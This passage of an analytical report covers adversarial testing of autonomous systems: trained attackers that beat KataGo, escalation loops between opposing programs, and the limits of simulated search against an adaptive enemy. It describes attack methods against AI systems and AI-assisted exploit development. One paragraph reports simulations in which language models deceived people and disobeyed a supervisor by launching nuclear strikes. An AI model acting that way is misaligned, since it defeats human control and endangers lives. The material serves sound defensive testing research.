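| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour to choose a move on a good home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate could be between about 58% and 84%, but it is almost certainly above 50%.

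The same attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to human amateurs. Elo-based selection, as in APL's Coliseum, would seldom pick such a low-rated specialist.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to repeat the attack without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone.

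Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the attacker kept predicting KataGo's replies, while the other programs replied differently. The human expert, who could adjust, also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

### Why self-play missed it

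Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. KataGo had also played millions of games against itself. An idealised form of self-play provably reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this is not guaranteed in real training.

Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play. David Wu, who created KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the network seems to apply rules of thumb for ordinary groups to rings, where they fail. One such rule is that an *eye*, an empty point inside a group that helps keep it alive, is usually false if the enemy controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. People also find this confusing at first but usually grasp it after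 a few examples.

Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. In self-play, the same network evaluates the position for both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe when defending, it makes the same mistake when attacking, so it is unlikely to try the capture that would expose the error. An opponent trained separately learns from its own results that the capture works. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, likewise suspect that playing only against an opponent with identical reasoning discourages exploration.

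### Patches and fresh attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions from the ring attack to start 0.08% of its self-play games. By the following May, the old attacker had lost all 50 games in one test against the retrained program. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variation of the same attack.

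Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training, and tried two other defences.

The first defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained partly against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the improved victim. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. This should have helped if KataGo misjudged rings because its network processed the board too locally.

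| Defence | Attacker trained afterwards | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
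| | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. More search largely protected KataGo against this attack, but not against the ring attacks.

The victim from the nine rounds beat every attacker it had trained against, so testers who kept those attackers as a standard test suite would have approved it. But the outside attacker, which took less than 5% as much computing to train as the victim, won four games in five against it at 512 visits. People find the new rings much like the old ones and no harder to defend against.

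The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the outside attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate, whereas the original attack had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would therefore help the defender.

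A later network shows why a system should be tested with an attacker trained against it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games from 24 positions containing rings, the existing attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. The mixed network was also stronger at ordinary Go. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues) reports that it won 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one. But the attacker had been trained against KataGo, not against either of these networks. Retraining KataGo had already reduced that attacker's wins to almost nothing, yet later attackers still beat it, so the 24% is weak evidence of robustness.

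KataGo switched to transformer networks for self-play in August 2026, according to its training log, and nobody appears to have published an attack on them. Wu says in the undated Go Magic interview that hand-made examples have corrected KataGo's judgment of the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved because rings can combine with other features of the board in too many ways.

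Testers should train a new attacker after every repair, because replaying old counterexamples shows only that the old attacks no longer work. A useful measure of progress is how much computation a new attacker needs to reach a given win rate, which is one of the ways Tseng and colleagues define robustness.

### Evidence beyond Go

The same cycle occurred in a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. An attacker trained from scratch against the repaired program then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

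More varied training can help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods which train two players together, including league play, generally produced policies harder to exploit than one trained alone. But an attacker beat the policy from one of the two-player methods in more than 90% of games. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, an attacker earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version of a self-play program and about 0.25 against later versions. Self-play evidently removed some of the program's weaknesses, although the attacker used a small network and a stronger attacker might have earned more.

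In robotics, the simplest attacks involve getting in the way. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot that had to move two boxes to a cart while a person moved nearby. A simulated person that was trained to make the robot fail learned to loiter in a corner, which made the robot freeze. The robot had trained only with a person who moved at random, so it was much easier to exploit than KataGo.

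Drone researchers have mostly used learned opponents to train better controllers. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained each drone against a mixture of frozen opponents so that it would not forget how to beat earlier ones. It then flew two real 10-centimetre drones against learned, scripted and human-controlled opponents in 42 flights. *AgilePE* (2026) found that self-play gave the best average results for both the pursuer and the evader across several groups of learned opponents. Neither result rules out a weakness that only a purpose-trained opponent would find, since KataGo would also have had an excellent average.

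Driving studies come closer to the frozen-victim design. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the surrounding vehicles to defeat a driving agent that has finished training among rule-following traffic. *AED* (2025) trains two or three cars at a time against each of three driving programs and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to vary the kinds of accident they try to cause. But Gleave and colleagues avoided driving because it depends on cooperation, so even the best policy may be exploitable. A crash may have been unavoidable and so, unlike a loss at Go to an opponent that amateurs can beat, does not prove that the victim was at fault.

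### From Go to war

Attackers are easier to train in Go than in war. The rules of Go are exact and a computer can simulate the game perfectly, so any trick that wins in training also wins in a real match. The attacker can lose millions of games and use up only computing time. An enemy who trained against a simulated drone would have to guess at its sensors, its software and the weather, and might learn a manoeuvre that works only in the simulator.

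Other features of Go favour the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and cannot jam a radio or hide from a camera. KataGo is also far better at its task than any person, which could be said of few autonomous weapons. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

The attacker's advantages matter most while it is looking for a weakness. Once the attacking program had found the ring attack, a person could learn it from game records and use it against other Go programs. An enemy might similarly find an attack that works on a captured or commercially available system and try it on a related one.

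Such an attack would not need to succeed often. At the 6.1% rate that the program achieved against Leela Zero, an enemy who made 50 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.061)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.96

That might be worthwhile with cheap drones, but not with crewed aircraft. A defender who recognised the pattern early could also change tactics before the fiftieth attempt.

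## Failures that arise between two opposing autonomous systems

An adversarial policy is trained to beat its victim, but two opposing systems can also produce a harmful outcome that neither side wanted, because each keeps reacting to the other. In such an *interaction failure*, both systems behave as designed. The repeated altitude crossings under TCAS and the circular instructions among three aircraft were failures of this kind. However, engineers had designed those systems to cooperate and could run every copy in one simulator. Opposing militaries do not share their software, so neither can test both systems together this way.

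### Two rules and their product

Suppose two armed forces patrol a border with autonomous systems, and each system answers the other's last action in proportion to its size, such as the number of shots fired. Side A answers at 1.3 times the size of B's action, and B answers at 0.7 times the size of A's. If B opens with an action of size 100, A replies with 130 and B replies to that with 91. Each full round multiplies the exchange by

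1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91

so it dies out. B's engineers then release an update that raises B's factor to 0.8, perhaps because a commander found the old replies too weak. The multiplier becomes 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the exchange grows.

| Rounds completed | Size of B's action before the update | Size after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 91 | 104 |
| 10 | 39 | 148 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 711 |

The exchange grows whenever the product of the two factors is greater than one. A's engineers know one factor and B's engineers know the other, so neither group can tell from its own factor whether the pair is stable.

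B's testers could easily approve the update, because every reply is still smaller than the action that provoked it. The new version also passes if they replay a recording of A's actions from an earlier exchange. Those actions shrank by 9% a round in response to the old B, so the new B's replies shrink just as fast, although they are about 14% larger than before. The recording cannot show how A would react to the larger replies.

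Testing B against a copy of itself is no better, because the multiplier is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the exchange dies out even faster than it did against A before the update.

### Delays and thresholds

When both sides reply in proportion, a delay only slows the exchange down. If every reply takes 10 seconds, 50 rounds of two replies each take about 17 minutes. If an officer needs an hour to approve each reply, the same 50 rounds take more than four days.

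Delays do more harm when both systems are trying to hold the same quantity steady. Suppose two opposing patrol boats each try to stay 1,000 metres from the other. At every step, each boat moves far enough to correct 40% of the error in their separation, but its information is two steps old. A current then pushes the boats 100 metres too close together. If only one boat reacts, the separation swings to 52 metres too far, then to 25 metres too close, and gradually settles. If both react, they correct 80% between them:

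eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − 0.8 · eₜ₋₂

Here e is the error in metres and t counts the steps. With the delay, the boats are 100 metres too close, then 156 too far apart, then 215 too close, then 320 too far apart, and they collide before the 40th step. With up-to-date information, they would have removed 80% of the error at each step. Even with the delay, each boat would have passed a test against a vessel that held its course.

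A threshold can make a pair stable after small incidents and unstable after larger ones. Suppose the factors are again 1.3 and 0.7, but B matches any action by A larger than 100. If B opens with 75, A replies with 97.5, B replies with 68, and the exchange dies out. If B opens with 80, A replies with 104 and B answers with 104. The exchange then grows by 30% a round and passes 1,000 in ten rounds. Testers who tried no incident larger than 75 would conclude that the pair was stable.

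*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which national leaders show toughness by programming red lines into their border drones, and each violation triggers a response that crosses the next line. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence that anyone would build such a system.

Thresholds can also prevent escalation. If both sides ignore every action smaller than 10, a stray shot never starts an exchange, even when the product of the factors is above one.

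### Two pricing programs and a biology book

In April 2011, two booksellers' programs drove the price of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about fruit flies, above $23 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post preserved by the AI Incident Database. At one point, used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each.

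Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, the two changes multiplied both prices by about 1.268 a day, a rise of almost 27%. When Eisen's lab first noticed the prices, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, which puts bordeebook's price at about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds bring it to $23.7 million, the peak Eisen reported.

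Each rule makes sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen's best guess is that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed to charge more than the rival. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped.

The spiral ended on 19 April, when profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the prices had started near those levels, they would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak. People could have intervened on any of those days, but they weren't watching. Nobody bought the book at the inflated price, so the mistake could be corrected without loss, whereas an exchange of fire could not.

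### Flash war

The military version of this idea is called *flash war*, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Investigators first blamed an automated sale that interacted with high-speed trading programs. Analysts later added other causes, including alleged manipulation by a trader, but they generally agree that automated trading made the crash worse.

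Paul Scharre compared autonomous weapons with stock trading in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Stock exchanges have regulators who can impose *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. In war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". By 2018 he was using the term "flash war" in *Foreign Policy*.

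*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how such a failure might start. In a crisis, two swarms of drones operate close together, and their software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack. A swarm that waits may lose the chance to fire. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or an unexpected turn by the other side, could then set off an exchange of fire. The article cites the fruit fly book and the flash crash as civilian precedents.

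Finite missile stocks limit the damage. In the two-rule example after the update, if B opens with a single missile, A will have fired about 198 missiles after 50 rounds if it has enough, but a force with 50 missiles would run out after about 24 rounds. Firing those 50 because of one stray launch would still be a disaster. Supply may become even tighter, since *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), a paper on AI in land war, warns of munitions shortages if industry cannot keep pace with faster targeting.

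Weapons also take time to arrive, and Scharre accepted in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI will not change this much. A missile may need 20 minutes to reach its target, and an exchange of missiles might last several hours. At 20 minutes per reply, ten hours allow 15 rounds in which each side replies once. The exchange would grow by only 80% with a multiplier of 1.04, giving leaders many chances to stop it, but about fiftyfold with a multiplier of 1.3.

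This objection is much weaker where decisions take longer than the weapons take to reach their targets, as with drones a few hundred metres apart. Scharre makes an exception for cyberspace, where a conflict could unfold in minutes, and expects that the competition to remove people from decisions will come much sooner there. He expects it to be 30 or 40 years before fighting on land, at sea and in the air is too fast for people to manage.

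The third objection concerns human commanders. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argued that common fears about AI in war overlook the larger process in which militaries use weapons, and judged the resulting risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire to be low. It was assessing fears about military AI in general. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, presents the sceptical argument as it applies to nuclear weapons, which is that militaries want to control their most destructive weapons and leaders avoid commitments that would take escalation decisions out of their hands. Horowitz also presents the opposite argument, that faster conventional war makes leaders fear losing before they can decide, and says there is too little evidence to settle the question.

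People have stopped dangerous sequences of events before. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more. But human involvement does not guarantee restraint. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. Nobody died, and the exchange ended after that one shot. The two forces were on the same side and could talk to each other afterwards.

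The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania replies that commanders short of time may defer to their machines, and that people may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt every side. In the two-rule example, halting one side is enough, because the other then has nothing to respond to. One bookseller ended the price spiral this way. Halting would be harder for a commander under fire, because the other side's attack might be deliberate, and a ceasefire would then leave the commander's forces exposed.

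The objections suggest that a worldwide war within minutes is unlikely with present weapons, but they are much less convincing as arguments against a local exchange of fire that kills people before anyone understands how it began. Testers can search for such exchanges in a simulator.

### Scoring an unstable pair

Testers can find interaction failures by treating the two programs as a single system under test. Both run in one simulation and react to each other, unlike the two copies in differential AST, which run in parallel without interacting. The search agent chooses the starting incident, the communication delays, the sensor errors and any lost messages. It must not make either program's decisions, because any escalation might then come from the search agent rather than the programs.

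The search also needs a graded score that rises before a serious failure occurs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests what to look for, using categories from dynamical systems theory. A pair of systems may settle at a *fixed point*, repeat the same pattern indefinitely in a *limit cycle*, or behave chaotically. Feedback between agents can dampen or amplify a disturbance, and the paper traces the application of this idea to military conflict back to Richardson's work, published in 1960.

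| Behaviour | Possible score | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | (1/n) · ln(xₙ/x₀), where x is the size of the exchange and n the number of rounds | −0.094 before B's update, +0.039 after it |
| Growing oscillation | Size of each swing divided by the one before | About 0.5 with one boat reacting, 1.4 to 1.6 with both |
| Failure to settle | Difference between the highest and lowest values in the last tenth of the run | Close to zero for one boat in a long run, large for two |

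The third score detects pairs that the first two miss. If two air-defence systems keep switching each other between low and high alert, the swings neither grow nor shrink, but the crews never get to stand down. To check for chaos, testers can run an incident twice, with a tiny change the second time, and measure how far the runs drift apart. A large gap would mean that one safe run is weak evidence that similar incidents would be safe.

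Suppose testers count a run as a failure when the exchange reaches ten times its initial size. With a multiplier of 1.04, this takes 59 rounds, so a simulation that stops after 50 rounds counts as a pass. But the growth score is positive from the first round. A search agent can use it to find worse delays or larger incidents, and testers can extend the runs that look suspicious.

Escalation is not necessarily a fault, since a ship attacked by successively larger waves of missiles should fire more each time. To find the source of an escalation, testers can repeat the run with one program replaced by a recording of its actions from a calmer run. If the other program still escalates, the fault is probably its own. If the escalation disappears, and does so again when the roles are reversed, it came from the interaction between the two programs. Gleave and colleagues used similar reasoning when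 they hid the blocker from the simulated runner.

The search should also consider how likely each failure is, as adaptive stress testing does. An exchange that begins only if three radios fail in the same second matters less than one that begins with a common radar error.

### An unknown program on the other side

All of this requires the other side's program, which testers do not have. They can still search over a family of plausible programs to find which kinds of enemy software would make their own system dangerous. Altmann and Sauer say that such interactions could not be tested or trained for in advance, and that nobody can foresee every outcome. They are right that testers cannot predict what a particular enemy's software will do, but the search does not depend on that prediction.

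In the two-rule example, B's engineers know that B answers at 0.8. They don't know A's factor, but suppose they think that it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The pair is unstable if

A's factor > 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

With the old setting of 0.7, the limit was about 1.43. The update therefore enlarged the dangerous part of the range from 7% to 25%, making B unstable against more opponents. A test against any single opponent could have missed this change. The percentages are not probabilities of escalation, because nobody has shown that every factor in the range is equally likely.

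To keep the interaction stable for every opposing factor up to 1.5, B's engineers would have to keep B's own factor below 0.67. That might leave B too weak to defend itself, so a commander should make the choice, as with missed attacks and friendly fire.

Real programs have many settings, not just one factor. A useful family of test programs would include some that respond late, ignore small actions, cross thresholds, misclassify warning shots or respond to a different incident. Testers could build this family from the enemy's published doctrine, recorded encounters, captured equipment and altered versions of their own software. Altered versions are the easiest source to use but the riskiest to rely on, because they may share the behaviors that make them stable when they interact.

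The search agent then picks an opponent from the family, along with the incident and delays. For each failure it finds, testers should report which opponent behavior triggers it: "this exchange escalates if the other side answers within two seconds and at more than 1.25 times". Intelligence officers can compare that with what they have observed. A single failing pair proves that the danger exists for that opponent, but not that any real enemy resembles it.

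A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because it covers only the family that the testers specified and the incidents they allowed. The result can also stop holding when either system is updated. In the example, a small update to B made a stable pair unstable, and the enemy can update A without telling anyone. If testers report a wide margin, such as stability against every factor up to 1.5, commanders get a result that will hold through more of those updates than a pass against one version.

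### Simulations of escalation

No published study seems to measure escalation between the control programs of two opposing weapons. Recent studies come close by simulating the movements of opposing swarms or by putting language models in charge of simulated countries.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated 40 drones attacking a valuable target and 40 defending it. The two sides had identical weapons, rates of fire and flight characteristics, and followed the same rules towards their own side. Their rules differed only in that attackers steered away from defenders, while defenders did not steer away from attackers. In the published example, the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target.

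A tester who examined either swarm alone would have seen no difference between them, so this is good evidence that outcomes can depend on how two sets of rules interact. It is not evidence about escalation, because the study measured the share of attackers that survived, and both swarms were already fighting when it began.

The studies of language models measure a different kind of escalation from flash war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. A model could also signal restraint while preparing to escalate. Players had to anticipate each other's moves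 rather than simply react to them, so the games test judgement and deception more than the rapid exchange of responses in flash war.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of twelve models, including Claude 3.5, o1 and Llama 3.3. In simulated settings, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being instructed to, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce the problem. These models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

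Many of these studies follow a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted its design to test legal and moral risks, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original set-up. In each simulation, one of five models ran eight countries, which chose among 27 actions over 14 days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models escalated. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

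Those findings alone do not show an interaction failure, because a model that tends to choose aggressive options would escalate against anyone, including countries that never responded. Testers would need runs against such passive countries to distinguish this tendency from an interaction failure. Escalation also varies by model. In another comparison that the 2025 paper cites, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

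A language model that picks a national policy once a day also has little in common with software that reads radar tracks and must fire within seconds. A government considering AI advisers for a crisis should take the wargame results seriously, but an engineer who wants to know whether two air-defence systems will provoke each other has to run those systems, or plausible substitutes, in the same simulator.

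## Whether search can stand in for an intelligent opponent

Live trials have to use stand-ins for the enemy, and such trials are scarce. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, notes that safety, security, cost and logistics limit them. Testers would therefore like to claim that if a thorough search in simulation finds no failure, an enemy will find no weakness to exploit.

Corso and colleagues come close to this when they write that a system is deemed safe if testers have adequately explored the possible disturbances and found no failure. They had ordinary safety in mind. Extending the idea to an enemy requires five premises:

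- the simulator contains every move open to the enemy;
- it responds to extreme conditions as the real world does;
- the definition of failure covers everything the enemy might want;
- the tester's search is at least as capable as the enemy's;
- neither side changes after the test.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

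### Moves missing from the simulator

A search agent can only combine moves that someone has programmed. The Michigan convoy search could attack only the GPS, but an enemy beside the road could also splash paint on a camera or dig a ditch. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 as proof that attackers adapt their means to whatever is likely to succeed. An air-defence simulator built in 2000 would probably have treated a hijacked airliner as a hostage crisis, so no search in it would have found an attack that used the airliner as a missile.

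The best reply is that testers need to foresee only the effects of the enemy's methods. A drone's software gets its information about the world from sensor and radio signals, so a search agent that alters those signals directly can reproduce the effect of any decoy, jammer or disguise, including ones nobody has thought of.

In practice there are far too many possible signals to search them all. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and almost all of them are patterns that no physical object could produce. To make the search manageable, testers have to decide which patterns an enemy could create, which brings back the original problem. Some attacks, such as corrupting the training data or bribing a mechanic, bypass the sensors.

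### Extreme conditions

Engineers check a simulator against measurements, mostly taken under ordinary conditions. Suppose they have measured how a drone handles in turns of up to 45 degrees of bank, and the simulator extrapolates from those measurements to steeper turns. If an enemy chases the drone into a turn at 70 degrees of bank, the simulator's predictions have no measurements behind them at that angle. Live flights could provide them, but a test range's safety rules are most likely to forbid the most extreme manoeuvres.

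Testers can stage any failure the search finds and correct the simulator if it was wrong, but this does not catch dangers that the simulator misses, like the one that appeared in Apollo's track tests. They can partly address this by also staging some of the extreme runs that the system passed, starting with those that came closest to failure.

### What the enemy wants

Suppose a surveillance drone must never crash and must fly home whenever it loses its radio link. An enemy who wants to move trucks through a valley unseen can jam the link for an hour. The drone flies home safely and the trucks get through, but the search records no failure because the drone met both requirements.

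The National Academies report offers a reply. Its models assume that the attacker tries to maximise whatever the defender tries to minimise, and the defender does better if the attacker is after something else. For example, if the worst possible attack destroys ten drones, an enemy with other aims will destroy ten at most. That is correct, but the limit applies only to the losses the defender is counting, which in the valley were crashes.

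This premise is the easiest to fix. Testers can ask intelligence officers what enemies might want, then write a separate specification for each aim, such as keeping the valley under observation for 50 minutes of every hour.

### The enemy's search

KataGo played millions of games against itself without exposing a weakness that a purpose-trained attacker found. More recent evidence comes from AI models that look for flaws in ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing a model called Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions differ, but it is unlikely that most of the 271 flaws were new, so the earlier model probably missed many of them in code it had searched.

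A tester can use the same tools as an attacker, has the source code and starts first. These advantages count on the day of the test, but a weapon may stay in service for 20 years while the tools improve. In May 2026, Anthropic expected models as skilled as Mythos Preview to become more widely available soon. The same month, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker the company had seen with an exploit that it believed AI had developed for a previously unknown flaw.

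This evidence applies most directly to a weapon's code. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser can test the attack on the real browser. A manoeuvre that defeats a simulated drone still has to work against a real one, so better AI may speed up the search for tactics less than the search for bugs.

### Changes after the test

*The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that the Pentagon can field new software faster than it can assess it, because traditional testing suits hardware with a fixed design, and warns that a single update could cause a chain of failures. Testers can partly address this by repeating the search automatically after every update, but the enemy can also change without notice.

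Repairing a flaw can even help attackers by showing them where it was. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes attackers whose program compared web software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked without human involvement. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents needed less information, finding a flaw when told only roughly what it was about.

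An enemy may not have a drone's code, but can watch how the drone behaves. If an update makes part of a fleet stop flying towards the low sun, observers can guess that glare was causing trouble and use it against the drones still without the update. Updating the whole fleet at once is therefore safer, although a bad update would then affect every drone.

The weakest of the five premises is that the simulator contains every move. More computing power improves the search, repeated testing accounts for the tester's own updates, and better specifications cover more of the enemy's aims, but none of these adds a missing move to the simulator. The search results also don't show that a move is missing, so testers have to learn of it from people or from the field.

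### Why likelihood fails against a chooser

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by their probability under the disturbance model. Suppose a drone has two flaws. An event that occurs in one encounter out of 1,000 triggers the first, and a manoeuvre that occurs in one out of a million triggers the second. Repairing the first flaw reduces accidental failures by 99.9%. But an enemy who discovers the manoeuvre will use it in every encounter, and the repair does not prevent the failures it causes. An attacker could likewise choose the sudden dives that the ACAS X researchers discounted as rare.

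An alternative is to estimate how likely the attacker is to choose each attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how making such an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose the defender's experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably not work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks that the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

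An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. If an unsure attacker copies whichever attack the defender's experts consider most likely to succeed, the experts' top-ranked attack will be the one used, even if they ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can investigate before choosing. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. If either plan succeeds against no protection, it kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000 if that plan succeeds, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000 if either succeeds.

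An attacker who cannot investigate will choose B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. If the defender has protected heavily against B, the expected number of deaths is

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

The same calculation gives the other entries in this table of expected deaths. In the last column, the attacker can investigate both plans and uses A if both would work.

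| Defence | No investigation | Attacker investigates B | Attacker investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Heavy protection against B is best only if the attacker cannot investigate. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should compare the largest number in each row and choose the row where it is smallest. Brown and Cox recommend this rule, called *robust optimisation*, and here it leads to light protection against both. An engineering team faces the same choice when it can either repair one flaw fully or reduce the effects of two.

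(Brown and Cox also write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker sometimes gives up. The chance of an attack does fall from 100% to 72%. But every attack that remains succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.)

Barry Ezell, whose method Brown and Cox were criticising, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answers that analysts cannot allow for knowledge that only the attacker has. This argument is stronger, because analysts can say that an enemy may have studied a drone's radar, but not what the enemy learned.

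Probability still matters for anything the enemy does not control. If a is the enemy's action and w is the weather and sensor noise, an attack's chance of success is

P(failure | a) = E[ 1{ f(a, w) ∉ ψ } ]

where the average is over w alone. Suppose an attack works only in fog, which covers the area for 1% of the year. An enemy who has to attack at a random moment will succeed 1% of the time. An enemy who can wait for fog will succeed every time, so the rarity of fog determines the delay rather than the result. Testers therefore also need to know how patient the enemy can afford to be.

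### Three objectives for the search

If likelihood no longer ranks the failures, the search needs another objective. One option is to look for the **worst case without probabilities**:

maximise L(a) over every action a in the simulator

where L is the expected loss. This needs no information about the enemy, but it tends to return attacks that only an enemy with unlimited resources could carry out.

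A second option is the **worst case within the enemy's limits**:

maximise L(a) subject to cost(a) ≤ budget, with a within the enemy's capabilities

The National Academies report recommends a version of this with three stages. The defender invests in defences, the attacker observes them and chooses the most damaging attack that money and technology allow, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. If d is the investment, a the attack and m the response, the defender solves

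min over d, max over a, min over m of damage(d, a, m)

The order matters because the attacker chooses after seeing the defence, d. If testers fixed the attack first and then chose the best defence against it, they would be assuming an attacker who never reacts.

The third option is a **probability over enemy types**. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe a method that draws a possible enemy at random, with particular aims, resources and beliefs, and works out which attack that enemy would choose. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each attack. If θ is a type, p(θ) its probability and a(θ) the attack it would choose, the expected loss is

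Σ p(θ) · L(a(θ))

Each objective can lead engineers to repair a different flaw first. Suppose a convoy of ten robotic trucks is vulnerable to three attacks:

| Attack | Cost | Trucks lost |
|---|---|---|
| False GPS signals | $100,000 | 4 |
| Swarm of decoys | $5 million | 7 |
| Stolen encryption keys | $50 million | 10 |

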